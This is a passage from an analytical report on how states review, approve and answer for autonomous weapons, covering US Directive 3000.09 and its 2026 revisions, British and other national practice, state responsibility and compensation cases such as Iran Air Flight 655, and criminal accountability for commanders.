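### Procedures in public, results in private

Only a minority of states, roughly twenty by published counts, are known to carry out legal reviews. The real number could be higher, since Article 36 does not require states to announce a review or its result. A few governments have described their procedures. Australia, for example, told the expert group in 2019 how it would apply its controls to autonomous weapons, from design to the assessment after a strike. But no state is known to have published a complete legal review of an autonomous weapon.

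States have a good reason to keep weapons reviews secret. An enemy who read a review listing the conditions in which a munition mistakes vans for tanks would learn how to fool the munition.

Outsiders learn little from the news that a weapon passed review, because they don't know how strict the review was. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a weapon can be used lawfully. If a strict review approves 90% of the weapons that can be used lawfully and 10% of those that cannot, an approval should raise the outsider's estimate to 90%. If a lax review approves 90% of the weapons that can be used lawfully and 80% of those that cannot, an approval should raise it to only 53%. A ministry can find out which kind of review it runs, but outsiders would have to know how many weapons failed and why.

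They would also have to know which reading of the law the reviewers used, because the American definition of an indiscriminate weapon, read literally, is looser than the ICRC's.

The reviewers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon. Their review can still be genuine, because the ministry has its own reasons to reject a weapon that wastes warheads on vans or attacks its own troops. But its interests diverge from those of civilians when the weapon is useful to the army and its mistakes harm people in another country. In those cases, an internal review is least likely to convince the civilians at risk.

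### The American approval process

The United States has published more of its approval rules than most countries. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version dates from January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on developing these weapons.

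The directive, which does not cover mines, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike.

The directive requires weapons to go through realistic trials against an enemy who adapts. They must finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request operator input. If engineers change the software after the first operational tests, they must test it again to make sure critical safety features still work.

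But the standard for passing is vague. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and gives no number. Instead, a senior official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds.

A strike can be unlawful without counting as unintended. The definition of an unintended strike covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, along with excessive collateral damage. If a commander deliberately sent a drone to destroy a civilian petrol station, and it hit nothing else, the weapon would have worked as the safety rules require. The legal review and the commander's duty to follow the laws of war, which is also in the directive, are meant to prevent such a strike.

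Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, that a testing plan exists, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before the weapon enters operational use, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials check the test results, the training, the controls and a full legal review. They must also verify that somebody will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings or use, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

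This process is serious on paper, but it is harder to say what it has done in practice. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who later oversaw the policy, confirmed before the 2023 revision that no part of the department had triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The best-known approval process for autonomous weapons had therefore approved none in about a decade. That might reflect restraint, or everything the services wanted might have qualified for an exemption. Later in 2023, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

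### Exemptions and the urgent-need waiver

Four groups of weapons need no senior review under the directive, though they still need ordinary approval and a legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects;
- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
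- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers.

The exemptions for defensive systems are reasonable for ship guns, which have long operated where civilians are rare. They are less obviously safe for the Patriot, because a rule about targeting objects such as aircraft does little to protect the people inside them. Patriots operating under human supervision shot down two friendly aircraft while defending troops.

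The semi-autonomous exemption leaves the most room for interpretation. It covers missiles that lock on to a target after launch, if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. A particular formation of tanks can count as a chosen target, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. A drone like the one at Zaporizhzhia might or might not qualify. If the crew picked out one petrol station and left only the aim point to the software, an American service that built the same drone could argue that an operator had selected the target, so the drone needed no senior review.

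The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Testing and legal review are still required, but senior officials no longer check that both were done, at a time when the people doing them are under the most pressure to hurry.

### Fewer people to check the tests

The directive relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office sets standards for realistic trials and evaluates the results for the weapons it oversees. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that much of its work duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. In its budget request the next year, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons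 Rules* (Liang, 2026).

The services still have to test their weapons, but the cuts weaken the only part of the process in which people outside the buying service examine its evidence. Hegseth's point about duplication is partly right for well-understood equipment. But when software can fail badly in unfamiliar settings, it is worth paying a second set of testers to try it in settings the first set did not choose.

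Other checks are short of people as well. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identify targets, while others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

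Ten officials are a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The principles are also non-binding guidance. Still, before an autonomous weapon enters service, Directive 3000.09 requires plans for monitoring it after deployment, and a project whose staff don't know whether monitoring will happen is not close to meeting that requirement.

### The April doctrine and the June order

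In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to strike, without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the document and described a new chapter on the future in a report republished by NDTV. The chapter describes an expected shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. According to the chapter, the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

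That sentence is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, holds commanders responsible for following the laws of war, and includes new material on reducing civilian harm. But it also tells officers and contractors what to prepare for, and it omits the ethical guidelines it calls necessary.

A Pentagon official asked about the doctrine said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The first assurance depends on which decisions count as critical. If deploying a weapon is the critical decision, every autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, even a mine. The second assurance is more definite, but it can be true only if "AI technologies" excludes older automatic systems such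 as the Patriot, which can fire without an operator's approval. Neither statement repeats what the directive requires, and an official's description of current practice does not bind the department in the future.

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Yearly reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but they also give officials a regular opportunity to loosen the rules. The memorandum's stated aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" suggests that the pressure will be toward loosening them.

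Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the pace. He asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and warned that adversaries might trigger accidents in hastily fielded weapons to turn host countries against American bases (Gallego, 2026). He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions instead of rewriting them from scratch.

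The 90 days ended on 3 September. In August, *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of directives, still showed the January 2023 version. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) It remains unclear whether the department has issued a successor. The 2023 text is the last version whose contents are public.

The 2023 review process rests on a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite for itself, but Congress could make the safeguards harder to remove. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the process into law, Liang reports. The bill would also require a means of stopping each system, records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Legal 500's *The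 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final bill.

### Faster reviews and a new command

Hegseth has shortened the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. His memorandum of 28 September 2026 sets a ten-day target for their legal reviews, starting once the lawyers have the information they need. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memorandum also requires approvers to treat delay as a risk and bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

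Ten days may be enough to review a jammer or an interceptor that targets only drones, and sharing test results between services saves work without losing evidence. The same timetable would work poorly for munitions that search for and attack vehicles. If engineers retrained such a munition every week and each update needed ten days of legal work, one team would have 520 days of reviewing to do each year. The reviewers would have to skip most updates or approve fixed limits in advance, such as a maximum false-match rate on test images that the engineers never see. The rule on material changes is also hard to apply, because a repeat review may be the only way to discover that an update has created a new risk.

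Two days after signing the memorandum, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. The command would be dedicated to building and providing such systems across the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. An internal memo of 30 November sets targets of nominating its commander by 7 January and reaching initial operation by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Creating the command requires legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress looks doubtful and that the memo's fallback is for the defense secretary to delegate existing powers.

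The current directive applies to the whole department, so it would cover the new command too. But the command's purpose is to get these weapons into use quickly, and the organisers want it to have powers like those of an armed service, including over buying. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems to expand. Combat is a realistic test of whether a drone destroys tanks, but a bad way to find out how often it attacks civilians, because the data would come from real attacks on civilians and the army may never collect it.

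### The British system

The United Kingdom has the same basic duty but administers it differently. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, says the policies of Australia's partners are worded in three ways but rest on "one legal substrate". The American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2022 the British government committed to "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Neither phrase specifies how much human involvement is required.

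Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out Britain's legal reviews of weapons. They examine a weapon at several points during its purchase, so they can object before the ministry has spent most of the money. The ministry has published a description of the procedure but does not publish the reviews.

In November 2024 the ministry added JSP 936, a set of rules on dependable AI. The rules cover all AI in British defence, from office software to weapons. Directive 3000.09 covers only autonomy in weapons, whether or not AI is involved. Under JSP 936, each part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks, refer the more serious ones to more senior people, and keep checking the system throughout its life.

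The British rules cover some software that the American directive omits, such as a program that only recommends targets to an officer. The American directive is more specific about autonomous weapons. It names the officials who must approve a weapon, when they must do so, and which changes require them to review it again. A British minister could presumably promise as much about a particular weapon as an American counterpart, but an outsider would find it harder to work out which checks the British promise depended on. In both countries, the government that buys the weapon also decides whether it passes review.

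### Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine

Much less is public about weapons reviews in the countries whose autonomous weapons are most likely to encounter civilians. Russia is bound by Article 36, but it has published no review of the V2U or the Molniya. If Russian lawyers examined the software recovered in Zaporizhzhia, they would have found petrol stations among its target classes and should have asked when, if ever, a petrol station is a lawful target. Russia has also resisted common standards for such reviews. American and Russian negotiators had the words "predictably" and "reliably" removed from the UN draft in September 2026, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which cites the Washington Post. Those words were vague, but they would have given reviewers in different countries common properties to test for.

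China is also bound, but it discloses little about who reviews its weapons. It has mainly published a definition. Since 2018 it has told the CCW's parties that the weapons of concern combine several features, including being impossible to stop once started and evolving by learning. A drone that operators could switch off and whose software stayed fixed would fall outside that description, even if it often mistook buses for troop carriers.

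Israel has long made loitering munitions that home in on radars. It has not joined the Protocol, but it has told the expert group that its military lawyers review new weapons. It does not publish the results of these reviews.

Ukraine is a party to the Protocol and is fighting a war in which slow reviews lead to deaths. Its defence ministry clears weapons for service through codification, a process it has shortened during the war and now uses to approve hundreds of models a year. Codification checks that a weapon meets its technical requirements and that the army can order it. There is no public information on whether lawyers also examine how a drone like the Hornet selects its targets. Ukrainian engineers can change a drone's software within days of learning how the Russians are fooling it, so lawyers who took even a month to review it would be examining a version no longer in use.

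## What a state owes when its weapon breaks the law

A government that approves its own weapons also has to answer for them under international law. The state is legally the easiest party to hold responsible for an autonomous weapon, because nobody has to identify a guilty programmer or officer first. But states rarely pay compensation for the harm their weapons do unless they choose to.

### Attribution and reparation

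The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001 in its articles on state responsibility. Lawyers widely regard the articles as customary law that binds every state, although they are not a treaty. They make a state responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

When an army uses an autonomous weapon, it is usually easy to attribute a violation to the state. Armed forces are organs of the state, so whatever soldiers do in that role counts as the state's own act, even if they disobey orders. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, applies this rule to autonomous weapons and finds that the commander's decision to use the weapon is enough for attribution. It doesn't matter who wrote the targeting software or made the computer it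 runs on. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I similarly makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and requires it to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands".

Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is less confident. He thinks it becomes difficult to attribute a weapon's actions to a state when the weapon behaves unpredictably and no person directed it. However, lawyers only need to attribute the launch to the state, so this difficulty does not leave a serious gap. A state is likewise responsible for a mine it laid, even if nobody chose the victim.

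A state that has breached international law must end any continuing breach and make full reparation. For deaths, that means compensation and possibly an acknowledgement or apology. The state may also have to offer "assurances and guarantees of non-repetition". After an unlawful drone attack on a petrol station, for example, it could withdraw the version of the software the drone used and remove petrol stations from the target classes. The law can therefore require a state to give a guarantee about its weapons, but only after a breach.

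A state may have broken the law long before the strike. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that states also have duties in peacetime, such as training their forces in the law and, for parties to the Protocol, reviewing new weapons. A party that fielded a munition without any legal review would be responsible for that failure even if the munition never hit a civilian. Showing that a state had reviewed a weapon badly would be much harder, because there is no agreed standard for a good review and states keep the results secret.

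### When everyone took reasonable care

Suppose an army tests a munition thoroughly, its lawyers approve it, and a careful commander sends it to a road where civilians almost never drive. The munition attacks a civilian bus anyway. The launch is clearly attributable to the state, but it is much less clear that the state has broken the law.

In 2020, Iranian air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran said its forces had mistaken the airliner for a missile. Soon afterwards, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic discussed such errors in a series of blog posts called *Mistakes of Fact When Using Lethal Force in International Law*. *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) sets out the possible rules for such a case. An honest mistake might excuse the state, might excuse it only if the mistake was also reasonable, or might not excuse it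 at all. *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, a reference page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, cites Milanovic's second post as an argument for an "objectivist" approach, which judges a state by what it did, not by what its agents thought they were doing.

The wording of the law gives this approach some support. The International Law Commission's articles do not require fault unless the particular obligation does. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", but its basic rule of distinction omits that word. If the basic rule covered only deliberate attacks, the drafters would hardly have needed to add "wilfully" to the grave breach provision. Bo and colleagues also quote a 2017 Swiss paper, which argues that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and harm caused by their autonomous weapons, including when they malfunction.

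The opposing argument rests on different words in the same treaty. Civilians must not be "the object of attack", and it is hard to make someone the object of an attack without meaning to. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of the few bodies to rule on state responsibility for violations of IHL, accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property. But it did not hold Eritrea liable for that damage, because the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians or other unlawful conduct. Pacholska also cites a 2017 British High Court ruling and the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States. In 2021 the United States told the expert group that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such".

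Pacholska concludes that an honest and reasonable mistake arguably does not violate the principle of distinction. That seems to be the better description of current practice, although the evidence for it is only two rulings and a few governments' statements. She illustrates the rule with an army base guarded by an automatic gun. Villagers fleeing an armed group approach after dark, carrying machetes to protect themselves, and the gun's software flags them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander authorises fire. If no other precaution was feasible, the state has not broken the law. In the other version, the gun fires without a human check. The state is then responsible, because a check was feasible and the commander used a weapon that skipped it.

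This comparison is easy because there are sentries to ask. When a munition is flying through radio jamming, there are none, so a state could argue that no further check was feasible. It would then matter whether the army should have sent that munition at all.

The excuse of honest mistake also fits an autonomous weapon badly because a mistake of fact requires a false belief. The sentries had one, but nobody believed that the bus was a tank. The crew believed only that the munition would rarely confuse the two, which may well have been true. An army that expects about ten wrong strikes from 10,000 munitions cannot plausibly call all ten surprises.

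The remaining question is whether taking the risk was lawful. If the ICRC is right that foreseeable false matches make a launch indiscriminate, the state owes reparation for the result. Under the looser American reading of the law, it might owe nothing for any of the ten strikes.

A state may still be responsible if the error is called a malfunction. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a purely mechanical failure, such as a jammed fin, as an event beyond the state's control, while an overlooked design fault can make the state responsible for a poor legal review. When software mistakes buses for tanks in unfamiliar scenery, the error looks more like a design fault, because the software is doing what its training led it to do.

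### Courts, immunity and politics

Even when a breach is obvious, there may be no court that can order the state to pay. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction. Some treaties include that consent in advance, but the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I do not, so a government usually has to frame its complaint as a breach of another treaty. The European Court of Human Rights can award money to individuals, but it has no jurisdiction over the July 2026 strike at Zaporizhzhia because Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022.

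Victims who sue in their own country's courts face state immunity, the rule that one state's courts do not judge another state's official acts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes, even though nobody disputed that the crimes had happened or that they were unlawful. Ukraine's Supreme Court has refused Russia immunity for war damage since April 2022, but a family with a Ukrainian judgment still needs Russian property to collect from, and most Russian state property abroad is protected by a separate immunity. A case about an autonomous weapon would be harder still, Mako points out, because the design and training data are likely to be classified.

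So compensation often depends on whether the victims' government takes up the claim and has influence over the other government. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. According to *Mistakes in War* (2024), the US military disciplined sixteen service members but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime, and it called the attack a "tragic accident". It offered families about $6,000 for each death as a gesture of condolence. The Afghan government depended on American support and brought no case. Iran was in a very different position after an American warship shot down one of its airliners.

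### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The crew mistook it for a hostile military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

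The United States soon offered to pay the victims' families *ex gratia*, meaning as a favour and without accepting any legal duty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries* (1989) concluded that the Pentagon's ordinary powers to settle claims did not cover combat, but that the government could use the Judgment Fund, a general pot of public money for court judgments and settlements. The fund pays for a settlement only if litigation is under way or imminent, a condition met partly because Iran had gone to court two months earlier.

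Iran had applied to the International Court of Justice on 17 May 1989. Because the court needed a basis for jurisdiction, Iran relied on two aviation treaties, the 1944 Chicago Convention and the 1971 Montreal Convention, rather than on the laws of war. The International Court of Justice's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, a summary of the case, records that the United States objected to the court's jurisdiction. The judges scheduled a hearing on that objection for September 1994, but a month beforehand the two governments asked for a postponement so that they could negotiate. (American courts had meanwhile dismissed a suit by some of the families against the United States and the makers of the ship's weapon system.)

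The two governments settled on 9 February 1996, more than seven and a half years after the shootdown. Under the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States paid $131.8 million, of which $61.8 million went to the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims. Families of wage earners received $300,000 per victim and other families $150,000, according to Briscoe's *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*. American officials said the remaining $70 million settled banking claims unrelated to the airliner.

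The American government said that none of the settlement money would go to the Iranian government, while Iran's government announced a payment to Iran that included $30 million for the aircraft, which American officials denied. In the agreement, the United States expressed "deep regret" but did not admit liability, and both sides agreed that the settlement would set no legal precedent. Iran dropped its case, so the court never decided whether the United States had broken the law or whether the crew's mistake was an excuse.

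The families got a much better result than most victims of war do. It required a hostile government willing to sue, treaties that might give a court jurisdiction, and a defendant that had wanted to pay something from the start.

### The claims process for Ukraine

Ukraine and its supporters are trying to build a claims system without Russia's cooperation. In November 2022 the United Nations General Assembly recommended a register of damage caused by Russia's invasion, and the Council of Europe set it up the next year. The register has accepted claims since April 2024 and now has 43 categories, 21 of them for individuals, according to LB.ua's *Уже подано 200 тисяч заяв а очікуються мільйони* (2026) ("200,000 claims already filed and millions expected"). One category covers the death of a close relative, so the families of the three people killed at Zaporizhzhia could apply.

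The register only records claims. A separate International Claims Commission for Ukraine will judge them and set the amounts, and a compensation fund will have to pay. The commission does not exist yet. Its founding convention, opened for signature in December 2025, needs 25 ratifications and enough guaranteed money for the commission to start work. Just Security (2026) counted three ratifications at the end of April. By 3 December there were eleven, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Реєстр збитків: можливості для заявників розширили* (2026) ("Register of Damage: more options for claimants"), which cites Ukraine's justice ministry.

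Russia has not joined the convention, and the fund has no settled source of money. Still, a family harmed by an autonomous weapon will probably not have to show what the weapon's software detected or whether its error violated the rule of distinction. The register covers harm from Russia's internationally wrongful acts in Ukraine, and the General Assembly has treated the invasion itself as such an act. Victims would lose this advantage if the weapon belonged to a state fighting in lawful self-defence. A Ukrainian family whose car was hit by a Ukrainian drone could use the register only if it could trace the harm to a Russian wrong.

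### Liability without fault

Some lawyers would avoid the argument about mistakes by making the state a surety, which would pay for certain kinds of harm whether or not it was at fault. International law currently has no general rule like this. Pacholska notes that it makes states liable for their objects only under special regimes, such as the one for objects launched into space.

Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches a satellite is absolutely liable for any damage the satellite does on the ground, so the victim does not need to prove carelessness. The convention's best-known test came in January 1978, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. No one was killed. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up and claimed just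 over 6 million from the Soviet Union, which agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million without admitting liability.

Even under absolute liability, the claim ended in a negotiated settlement that covered about a fifth of the cost. The circumstances were unusually favourable, since the two countries were at peace, satellites rarely hit anything, and nobody seriously doubted whose reactor it was. In a war, thousands of drones from both sides might fall on the same region, and the government that owed the money would be fighting the government claiming it.

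The American law professor Rebecca Crootof made the best-known proposal for weapons. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she argued that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Nobody could then be punished under criminal law, so she proposed making states liable for these "war torts", much as people can be sued for civil wrongs under domestic law. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

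The broader version would cost states far more, so they would be less likely to agree to it. But it avoids a serious flaw in a scheme limited to autonomous weapons. If an army had to pay for civilians killed by its drones but not by its artillery, it would have a financial reason to use artillery, even where the drones were safer.

Either version would guarantee compensation, not lawful conduct. It would prevent harm only if the cost made armies more careful.

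### Whether the bill would make armies more careful

Much depends on the size of the payments, as a rough calculation shows. If an army uses 10,000 drones, 1% of them strike the wrong object, and each wrong strike kills three civilians, 300 civilians die. Better software and more testing could cut the error rate to 0.1% and the deaths to 30.

| Payment per death | Bill at a 1% error rate | Bill at 0.1% | Saving |
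|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000, about the Iran Air average | $75 million | $7.5 million | $67.5 million |
| $6,000, as at Kunduz | $1.8 million | $180,000 | $1.62 million |

The improvement would save the army money if it cost less than $67.5 million at the Iran Air rate, or less than $1.62 million at the Kunduz rate. Both limits assume that every family gets paid. If only one claim in ten succeeded, the limit at the Iran Air rate would fall to $6.75 million.

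The cost of compensation also has to reach the people who can prevent the harm. If a general fund like the Judgment Fund covers it, the navy pays nothing from its own budget, and the officers who chose the weapon may never hear about the cost. A government could correct this by charging the service that used the weapon, but the service might then become less willing to record its errors, since each one would cost it money. A no-fault scheme at least limits the damage to the state's reputation, because paying would not mean admitting a crime.

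Paying can even make people less careful. In an experiment in Haifa, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, apparently because parents came to see the fine as the price of a service. Armies differ from parents, and a payment of $250,000 is far larger than a fine of a few dollars. But a commander who knows that the treasury will compensate any victims might similarly feel more entitled to take the risk.

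There is better reason to expect that armies would learn from investigating claims. A lecture at the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law in Cambridge, based on *Mistakes in War*, argued that some errors are predictable and avoidable, and happen because the military system does too little to learn from earlier ones. A claims office that established what each drone hit would collect data on false matches in real combat, which no test range can supply. Engineers could use that data to correct the software, whatever the size of the payments.

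All of this concerns harm that an army would rather avoid. But if the software at Zaporizhzhia was trained to attack petrol stations, somebody wanted them destroyed. The General Assembly declared in November 2022 that Russia must make reparation for its violations in Ukraine, but Russian forces were still attacking petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia nearly four years later.

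## When commanders, operators and programmers can be punished

A state that wants to destroy petrol stations may be willing to pay for them afterwards, or may expect never to have to. Criminal law puts pressure on individuals instead, because a commander imprisoned for a war crime bears the punishment personally. But criminal courts generally convict people only for harm they intended or knew about, and an autonomous weapon can kill civilians without anyone intending it or knowing that it would.

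### The accountability-gap argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this objection in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, and Human Rights Watch developed a version for international criminal law in *Mind the Gap* (2015).

1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war unless somebody can answer for the people it kills unlawfully.
2. The weapon cannot answer for them. It has no intentions, international courts try only human beings, and a machine can neither suffer from a punishment nor learn from one.
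3. It is fair to punish a person only if they intended the harm, or if they knew of it and could have prevented it.
4. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so its commander, operator and programmers may neither know of an unlawful strike nor be able to prevent it.
5. Nobody will therefore be able to answer for some unlawful deaths, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own but cannot fairly be blamed for what they do. Human Rights Watch adds that punishment deters crimes and gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty person condemned. It concludes that states should ban fully autonomous weapons.

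Hardly anyone disputes that a machine cannot be held responsible for what it does. The people involved lack knowledge and control in some strikes but not others. Sparrow was thinking of sophisticated artificial intelligence, and Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. The drones over Zaporizhzhia seem much cruder, and somebody chose what they would learn to attack. Human Rights Watch also accepts that a person who deploys a weapon to kill civilians is guilty of a war crime, so the argument concerns strikes that nobody intended.

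Crootof points out in the 2016 version of *War Torts* that nobody is directly liable unless a person acted wilfully, whether lawyers treat the weapon as a tool or as something like a soldier.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

A war crime consists of an act and a state of mind. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), defines the crimes the court can try. Additional Protocol I has its own list of "grave breaches", and its parties must prosecute suspects in their own courts or hand them over to another party for trial.

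| Crime | Act | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking civilians (Rome Statute) | Directing an attack at civilians, even if nobody is hurt | Intentional |
| Attacking civilians (Additional Protocol I) | Making civilians the object of an attack that causes death or serious injury | Wilful |
| Disproportionate attack (Rome Statute) | Launching an attack that will do "clearly excessive" civilian harm | Intentional, and knowing that it will do such harm |
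| Disproportionate attack (Additional Protocol I) | Launching an indiscriminate attack that will do excessive civilian harm and that causes death or serious injury | Wilful, and knowing that it will do such harm |

Suppose a munition destroys a bus full of civilians. The commander who launched it meets the mental requirement for the crime of attacking civilians under both treaties if they wanted this to happen or were practically certain that it would. Negligence, where the commander never thought about the risk but should have, is not enough under either treaty. The dispute is therefore about recklessness, where the commander saw a real risk to the bus and took it anyway without good reason.

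Recklessness is probably enough under the Protocol. In the ICRC's 1987 commentary, "wilfully" covers a person who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia agreed in the cases of Pavle Strugar, a general convicted over the shelling of Dubrovnik, and the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić. Some scholars still dispute this reading, according to a 2022 study by Bo and colleagues published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

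The Rome Statute seems to set a stricter test for intent. Under its general rule, Article 30, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Many scholars conclude that this excludes recklessness. Others argue that "intentionally" in Article 8, which lists the war crimes, has a broader meaning that covers a user who accepts a high probability of hitting civilians. Until the ICC settles the question, a national court that follows the Protocol could treat a launch as a crime when the ICC would not.

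Large numbers of launches make the knowledge requirement harder to apply. If a munition strikes the wrong object once in a thousand uses, a crew that launches one has little reason to expect a mistake. A general who orders 10,000 launches can be more than 99.99% sure of at least one mistake. But the general has not directed any of those strikes at civilians, any more than a general who orders an artillery barrage has directed the few stray shells he expects. A prosecutor could charge the general with disproportionate attack instead, but would have to show that the general knew the expected harm was clearly excessive, which would be difficult if nearly all the other launches destroyed tanks.

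The two treaties also have no separate crime of failing to distinguish between civilian and military objects, and failing to take precautions is not a war crime by itself. A prosecutor can use such a failure only as evidence that the commander meant to hit civilians.

### Commanders and their subordinates

Article 28 of the Rome Statute also makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, so this rule looks like the obvious way to close the gap.

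Human Rights Watch gives four reasons why command responsibility would not work if the subordinate were a machine. A machine cannot commit a crime, because it has no state of mind. Its commander may have no warning of what it is about to do. The commander may be unable to stop it in time and cannot meaningfully punish it afterwards. And a weapon designed to operate independently may not be under anyone's effective control.

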